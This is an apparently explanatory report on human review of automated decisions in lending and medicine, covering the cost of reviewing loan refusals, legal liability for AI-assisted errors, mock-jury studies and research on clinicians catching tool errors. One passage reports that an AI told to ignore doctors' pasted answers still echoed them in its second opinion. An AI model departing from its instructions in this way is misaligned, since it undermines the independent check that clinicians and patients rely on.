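Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its model refuses 4,000. Of these refusals, 200 are wrong, meaning the lender would have approved the loan if it had known the facts. A review takes half an hour and costs €20. As in the earlier example, the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong decisions and overturns 4% of sound ones. The lender earns €200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €1,500 on one that defaults. If given a loan, 3% of wrongly refused applicants would default, compared with 15% of rightly refused ones.

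| | Every refusal reviewed | 400 contested, borrowers know the reasons | 400 contested, borrowers do not know the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among those reviewed | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 120 | 60 | 12 |
| Sound refusals overturned | 152 | 12 | 15 |
| Expected profit from the new loans | €9,520 | €8,280 | €950 |
| Cost of review | €80,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

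Reviewing every refusal is too expensive, and the reviewer overturns more sound refusals than wrong ones. Reviewing only contested refusals costs the lender 80 cents per application and doesn't delay any approvals. It works much better if borrowers know why the lender refused them. Someone who learns that the reason was a bill she has paid will probably contest the refusal, while someone who does have unpaid bills is less likely to. The middle column shows the results if half of the wrongly refused applicants contest, compared with about 8% of the others. The last column shows the results if borrowers can't tell whether the lender made a mistake. The reviewer then sees the same mix of cases as when reviewing every refusal, and mostly wastes time.

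The explanation is therefore worth a good deal even to the lender, because it directs the reviewer to cases that are likely to contain errors. American lenders already have to give reasons, and could add a human review fairly cheaply. (Whether the reviewer's discretion would make lending fairer is a separate matter.)

On these figures, the lender gains only €280 from contested reviews, so it has little reason to offer them voluntarily. But if each of the 60 borrowers whose refusals the reviewer corrects would otherwise have paid €300 extra for a loan elsewhere, together they save €18,000.

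The calculation is much less favourable for very small loans. A lender that earns €5 on a purchase of €150 loses money on every €20 review, even if the reviewer always reaches the right answer. The EU directive still gives the customer the right to a review, and lenders will be most tempted in these cases to have an employee confirm the automated decision without examining it.

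## Who is held responsible when a tool's advice causes harm?

A successful appeal gets a borrower a new decision, but it can't undo harm that has already happened. A patient left disabled by a missed diagnosis needs compensation, and so may a customer whose bank lent him more than he could repay. Medical claims are usually made first against the clinician who made the decision, while financial claims are made first against the institution.

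### A missed bleed

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a sudden headache. Software checks his CT scan and does not flag it. The radiologist sees nothing either and reports the scan as normal, and the hospital sends him home. But he had a small bleed in the brain, and a larger one a few days later leaves him disabled.

To win a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The dispute is usually over whether she breached it by failing to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that both countries have moved away from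 simply asking what doctors customarily do. An American jury decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while a German court relies heavily on an expert it appoints.

A radiologist who misses a bleed because she relied on software that failed to flag the scan is negligent if a careful colleague would have seen it. If the bleed was so faint that careful radiologists often miss ones like it, she was not negligent, however badly the patient suffered.

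Now suppose the software did flag the bleed, and the radiologist wrongly dismissed the bright spot as harmless calcium. The legal test is the same, but the hospital's records now show that she was warned before the patient came to any harm and rejected the warning. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors that a missed abnormality was excusable once somebody has pointed it out to them.

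### What medical boards expect of the doctor

A doctor also answers to the state board that licenses her, whether or not the patient sues. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) says that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should be accountable for any harm. Payne points out in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024) that this applies even if the hospital supplied the tool. The FSMB's policy is a recommendation to the boards, which have their own powers. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), for example, lists penalties from a letter of concern to loss of licence.

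Under the FSMB's policy, a doctor who follows a tool's advice should be prepared to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should record her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. Even if nobody can trace how the tool reached its output, the doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of that output.

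The FSMB also expects doctors to know about a tool's design and training data. That is a lot to ask when clinicians rarely open the model cards containing this information and the federal duty to supply the cards ends on 28 December. The FSMB says hospitals should give doctors training and reports on each tool's performance. But medical boards regulate only the people they license, so they can discipline a doctor who didn't understand a tool but not the hospital that told her nothing about it.

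In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to revisit the policy, with particular attention to tools that work with little or no physician supervision, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026).

### The hospital and the software maker

A hospital generally answers for the negligence of staff it employs, so the patient can usually sue it as well as the radiologist. This is more complicated in the United States, where many radiologists work for independent groups. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by buying software that nobody had tested on its type of scanner, ignoring earlier reports of missed bleeds, or giving its radiologists too little time for each scan. To prove such negligence, the patient's lawyer needs the hospital's purchasing and monitoring records.

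In the United States, patients who sue the software's maker rely mainly on state product liability law and must show that the product was defective or its warnings inadequate. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Most states follow the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a maker that adequately warns the doctor has no separate duty to warn the patient. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found in 2020 that courts in Britain and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Some makers of autonomous tools now accept liability for the tools' errors, but the maker of a decision-support tool can argue that the clinician made the decision.

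European patients will soon have a better claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that come onto the market after that date. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless.

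A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. One missed bleed doesn't prove that the software is defective. If the maker openly states that its software misses one bleed in ten, and the radiologist was careful, the patient may have no claim against anyone. The patient's case is stronger if the software missed far more bleeds than the maker stated, or if an update made the software worse.

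The directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a maker that ignored the article's human oversight requirements could face this presumption. The maker can't pay the patient less on the grounds that the radiologist should have caught the mistake, although national law may let it recover part of the money from her or the hospital.

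The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a borrower who is denied a loan because of a software error can't claim under it.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Courts have decided very few negligence cases about clinical AI, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, so the best evidence on how juries might react comes from experiments. (Patients have also sued insurers over software used to refuse cover, but those cases raise different questions.)

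Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
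| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors saw how often its "normal" results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case, but the share of jurors against her was nearly 20 percentage points higher when she had disagreed with a correct AI than when she had used no AI. Bernstein calls this a possible "AI penalty". When the AI agreed with her, the share fell only from 56% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Bernstein suspects that people see AI as almost infallible, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes errors.

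A second experiment by the same group used the brain-bleed case and 282 new participants to test whether reading the scan twice would change the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so the extra reading removed most or all of the penalty. However, the extra reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that it is not known whether it would protect her when the AI also misses the abnormality.

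Treatment advice is somewhat different, because a tool can recommend something other than standard care. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would stop doctors from following such advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding German adults and German physicians. In each version, a doctor gives a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, with or against the AI's advice, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. The averages from the later experiment were:

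| Dose given | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All three groups thought the doctor's decision more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave, although two of the six differences could be due to chance. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, while choosing the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. The earlier worry therefore looks misplaced, at least for tools that a hospital already uses routinely. However, these are ratings of one invented case, not verdicts, and the 248 German physicians came from academic hospitals and may differ from court-appointed experts.

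### Why agreeing is safer for the doctor

Both sets of experiments suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid blame should agree with the tool. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients.

The earlier screening example shows how much harm this could do. The reviewer who checks the tool's alerts spares 2,970 people an unnecessary follow-up but misses 36 real cases. If she accepts every alert, she never has to defend those 36 misses, but 2,970 more people have tests they don't need. Accepting every alert might still be the right policy for a dangerous condition, but she would be choosing it because patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan, without having compared the harms.

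Defensive agreement can also reduce errors. When a tool errs in only 5% of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 5.8%. If fear of a lawsuit made her accept every recommendation, the rate would fall back to 5%. But the hospital would then be paying for a review that never changes a decision, and the patient would have no protection against the tool's mistakes.

### A loan the customer could not afford

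Suppose a British bank uses a vendor's software to estimate applicants' income from their bank transactions. After an update, the software starts to count transfers between a customer's own accounts as income. It estimates one customer's monthly income at £2,300 when he takes home £1,600, and recommends a £10,000 loan. A loan officer approves it, and within a year the customer can't keep up the payments.

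A borrower can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms. If the ombudsman finds that the bank failed to check properly whether the borrower could afford the loan, it will typically tell the bank to refund the interest and charges. The borrower doesn't need to sue the loan officer or find out who wrote the software.

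A bank can't pass responsibility for a tool's advice to the vendor that supplied it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, repeated this in November in its statement on agentic AI. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior management remain accountable when an outside company supplies the technology. Under EU law, financial firms also remain fully responsible when they use technology bought from others.

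The bank can try to recover its losses under its contract with the vendor. If the faulty update affected 2,000 customers and the average refund is £900, the bank owes £1.8 million. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £200,000, the bank bears the other £1.6 million. It therefore has good reason to test updates before using them. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports that the regulator considers overreliance on suppliers a risk in itself.

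### The executive with her name on it

Britain also holds individual executives responsible through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 after the financial crisis. Firms must give senior managers clear responsibilities, and regulators approve the managers before they start. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban her, but only if it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

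In the example, the head of lending would probably not be held responsible if her staff had tested the update and she suspended the software as soon as complaints revealed the error. If loan officers told her about the error in March and she kept using the software until September, she would likely be held responsible.

The government and regulators are trying to halve the regime's administrative burden. They published the first changes on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later. These changes, set out in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), simplify matters such as criminal record checks, references and temporary cover for absent managers. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out a second phase, which needs an Act of Parliament and would let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. It would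 also remove the statutory requirement for firms to certify each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, leaving regulators to decide what replaces it. Senior managers would remain personally accountable under both phases.

The regime has no separate role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who is responsible for a large firm's technology. But the head of lending is responsible for bad loans, and British banks that use internal capital models must also name a manager responsible for model risk. A bank should decide which of these managers is responsible for the software before the software fails.

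What counts as reasonable steps is less clear. The law firm Linklaters reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked in January for guidance on this by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice, including on governance and accountability. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) expects closer scrutiny but no new rules specific to AI. The lawyer David Rundle argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects. Managers may learn more from the first enforcement cases. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect some, after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 firms.

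### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human in an automated system may be there mainly to take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator nearest to an accident similarly absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the companies behind it.

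A reviewer who has three seconds per case or lacks the power to override a tool can be blamed for decisions they have little control over. Polish employment advisers were in a similar position when their managers discouraged them from changing an algorithm's classifications. The Federation of State Medical Boards' policy risks doing the same to doctors, since it makes them responsible for tools that they often did not choose and whose performance data they may never see. The policy might even weaken oversight, because a hospital that can blame the radiologist has less reason to fix the software.

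The reply is that people are more careful when they have something to lose. If nobody in particular answers for a decision, each person can assume that somebody else has checked it. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that volunteers using an automated aid in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias if they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But those volunteers could check the aid against other instruments, and they were accountable for being right. Bernstein's radiologist has a different incentive, because she is judged more harshly for the same error if she disagreed with the AI.

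Both arguments can be right about different people. A head of lending can hire more reviewers, delay an update or drop the vendor, so the threat of a fine may lead her to do something useful. It's reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for reading each scan carefully, but she can't retrain the software or change the rota. Elish's objection therefore applies less to the Senior Managers regime than to the FSMB's policy, but it still applies. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* argues that generative and agentic tools work faster than any human oversight function can follow. An executive responsible for such a tool may have no practical way to control it except to limit what it can do or switch it off.

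### What liability does to the tool

Liability rules also affect how makers and hospitals set up the software. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the patient's images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If the record shows only that the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, that record mostly helps the patient's lawyer. A fuller log would also show that she examined the area for two minutes, or that she had 60 other scans to read that hour, which suggests the hospital was at fault instead.

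Requiring doctors to record why they overrode a tool can discourage them from overriding it. The FSMB asks doctors to document why they departed from a tool's advice, but only to be prepared to explain why they followed it. A developer might turn this into a screen where accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a typed paragraph, which would give a busy doctor one more reason to agree. Hospitals could require a brief reason in both cases, or have radiologists record their own reading before the software shows its result, as in the second mock-jury experiment.

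Software makers that expect more lawsuits over missed bleeds than over false alarms can protect themselves by making the tool flag more scans, which leaves reviewers with more alerts to dismiss and more rejections to defend. Hospitals can give those reviewers some protection by measuring how often the tool's alerts are wrong. A radiologist who can show a jury that 85% of the alerts are false has a much better explanation for dismissing one.

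## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of their tools?

A radiologist can be negligent for missing a bleed that her software missed too. In experiments that allow a rough estimate, clinicians corrected between about 20% and 60% of a tool's errors (c) and failed to accept about 10% to 20% of its good advice (w). Few researchers report c and w directly, so most of these estimates come from simple arithmetic on published results.

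### Wrong ratings and missed cancers

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with the help of ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. In fact the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives these results:

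| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives c. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives w, which is between 18% and 20%. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones but were hardly any better at accepting good advice.

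The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as evidence that bad advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but not as an estimate of how often it does so at work. The problem may not be specific to machines, since in another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

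A tool can also mislead clinicians by flagging nothing. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI, according to Sánchez. The study was small and its cases included an unusually large share of AI errors, but the drop is worrying because these readers could find most of these cancers without help.

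False AI marks misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a 2025 study of AI that marks aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the same scans had false AI marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to false marks.

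### Explanations that did little

A common remedy is to have the tool show its reasoning. The FDA's fourth criterion similarly requires that the clinician be able to review the basis of the advice.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of AI predictions on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states in 2022 and 2023. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers gave 226 clinicians AI predictions with explanations and gave the other 231 predictions without explanations, according to The Hospitalist.

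Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not reverse the fall, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians the information they needed to reject the advice, but they mostly didn't use it.

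These figures roughly imply that such a tool improves clinicians' accuracy overall as long as less than about 28% of its advice is biased in this way. But a hospital can't rely on its clinicians to report that the share is too high, because clinicians failed to recognise the biased advice. It would have to find out through model oversight.

Explanations may not add much either when the AI's advice is generally good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction. The 0.8-point gain from highlighting could easily be due to chance.

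### Language models with citations

Language models can explain their advice in ordinary prose and cite the texts they used, which should make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology doctors who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. The doctors then saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

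The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those, so c was about 34%. Of the 644 decisions in which the model was right, the doctors got 67 wrong, so w was about 10%. The doctors did much better with the model than without it, but the model alone would have been right 87.5% of the time. Compared with simply accepting the model's answers, review removed 31 errors and added 67. Review would be worthwhile only if the errors it removed were on average more than about 2.2 times as harmful as those it added.

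Citations seem to have affected which errors the doctors caught. In 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that doctors did not reliably notice when this happened.

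These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize the quality of the citations. On harder questions, wrong answers may look well supported and doctors may be less sure to begin with. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that clinicians who can read a tool's sources will catch its mistakes.

### Planted errors and real ones

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

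Doctors with error-free advice named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice had planted errors in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the second group was right in about 62% of the flawed cases. That makes c about 62% and w about 10%, provided that the planted errors changed the leading diagnosis. But c was probably lower among doctors who read the bad advice, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

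The table compares these estimates with the pooled experiments of Berger and colleagues. The last column gives the tool error rate above which review reduces total errors.

| Reviewers and task | c | w | Error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists rating mammograms | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Very experienced radiologists rating mammograms | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Dermatology doctors answering exam questions | 34% | 10% | 24% |
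| AI-trained doctors diagnosing written cases | 62% | 10% | 13% |
| Pooled experiments in several fields | 45% | 18% | 29% |

A hospital would be unwise to buy a diagnostic tool that was wrong a quarter of the time. With more accurate tools, reviewers like these would introduce more errors than they corrected, although the errors they corrected might be more dangerous.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes a language-model tool used in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Expert reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The clinicians kept out the other 48, or 42%, which is within the range found in the experiments. In 118 visits, which may overlap with those 115, the tool fully removed an existing risk. A later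 trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm attributed to the tool.

Some evidence suggests that doctors at work do not simply copy a tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it also suggests that the chatbot had little influence on the doctors' decisions.

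### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results on different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on the task and on who was better at it:

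| Kind of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People chose between set options | −0.27 |
| People created text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People alone were better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

Two of the tasks illustrate the last two rows. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Since the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, the difference between 90% and 69% came entirely from c and w. To get from 73% to 90%, the people sorting birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at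 a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This explanation implies that the more often a tool outperforms clinicians, the less able they may be to tell which of its answers are wrong. The experiments predate today's language models, but later experiments fit the pattern. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

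*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported better results on the same cases. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. The 70 doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the tool's analysis after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it before. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher.

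Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for the gain. They may be right, but the trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and only 8% of its participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The tool also did some harm. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 36%.

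### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

Review can reduce errors much more when most of a tool's alerts are wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a health-record company, before any independent researchers evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time (an AUC of 0.63), compared with 50% for guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that random alerts would have had a similar specificity in two county emergency departments.

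Individual doctors and nurses could not easily have discovered this because they saw one alert at a time, and a patient who did not have sepsis might have developed it later or recovered because of early treatment. They did notice the number of alerts. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020 after nurses complained, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The first COVID-19 patients had arrived a few weeks earlier, and the change in patients may have made the model less accurate. According to the study, even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched.

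Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to fewer alerts after receiving too many. Suppose that 12 of 100 alerts are correct and an exhausted nurse ignores 90 of the 100 at random. She dismisses about 79 of the 88 false alarms, so c is 90%, which looks excellent. But she also dismisses about 11 of the 12 real cases, so w is 90% too. Automation bias has the opposite effect, making both shares low, but in both cases the reviewer is not distinguishing good advice from bad.

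The 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, was more encouraging. Clinicians had to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours rather than later. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they did not assign prompt confirmation at random. Wards where staff respond quickly to alerts may also be better at treating sepsis, so some of the difference may not be due to the software.

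Epic has since released a second version of its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, well above the first version's 0.63. But the results varied a good deal between institutions, most alerts were still false, and staff still received too many of them.

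An AUC for whole hospital stays can make such a model look more useful than it is to the person receiving the alerts. The model keeps recalculating each patient's risk, so a patient who never develops sepsis may set off ten alerts in a week. Researchers count these as one false alarm if they analyse the stay and as ten if they analyse each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported both analyses for the new version in 2026. For whole stays, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. For single predictions, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts, or one in 25, were correct. If a nurse needs five minutes to check an alert, she spends about two hours checking alerts for each correct one.

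### Do clinicians lose skill?

A reviewer can correct a tool only if she could have done the work herself, and she may get worse at that work if the tool usually does it for her. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The researchers counted only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

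The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Critics object mainly to the study's design. As Sánchez points out, the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The study covers only one country and three months of exposure. It cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention on days without the tool, or whether they would have recovered with practice.

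Even if the whole fall was a loss of skill, the tool might still be worth having. In a separate trial with 685 patients, similar AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that gained 14.4 percentage points with the tool and lost 6 without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the tool in at least 30% of colonoscopies. The loss matters more for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also find fewer of those the AI misses. Managers would notice this only if they periodically tested doctors without the tool, as the EDPS checklist recommends.

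### Designs that researchers have tested

The most popular proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. In radiology, this lets them search the whole image before any marks appear. Marks shown from the start may change how radiologists search, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Searching first could help radiologists find cancers that the software misses, since the British readers found far more of these cancers without AI.

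The direct evidence is less encouraging. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better overall than those who saw it first, and scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial had no planted errors and the AI was better than the doctors, so being more easily influenced by it mostly helped. The dermatology doctors also answered first, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model. Mock jurors judge a radiologist less harshly if she reads the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, but that doesn't show that she makes fewer mistakes.

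The order also affected the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and in 48% of sampled cases the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. Although the AI had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers, its second opinion was not really independent. Software could avoid this by producing the AI's analysis before showing the AI the doctor's answers.

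Showing the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit. In this study, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light colour and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

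The traffic light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, for example because the published literature is misleading, other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. The researchers also tested the two kinds of information together, so it is unclear how much the traffic light contributed.

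Selective alerts aim to give the reviewer less advice. Sebin and Sebin report that a 2023 experiment reduced automation bias by withholding some of the AI's recommendations. For sepsis, the study of Epic's new version in four health systems recommends silencing some alerts. The evaluation that compared stays with single predictions suggests that sending staff only one alert per patient would cut false alarms from 24 to about six for each real case. However, a nurse who rightly dismissed that alert would get no second one if the patient later became ill. Somebody else could screen the alerts before they reach the doctor, but Sebin and Sebin note that this only moves the work to that person.

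Training is the easiest remedy for regulators to require, and under the EU AI Act reviewers are expected to remain aware of automation bias. The doctors in the 2025 Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The training may well have helped, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show how untrained doctors would have done. The traffic light improved the scores of doctors who were already trained, which suggests that a warning about a particular recommendation can help even those who know the general risk.

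## Do loan officers' overrides make lending better or fairer?

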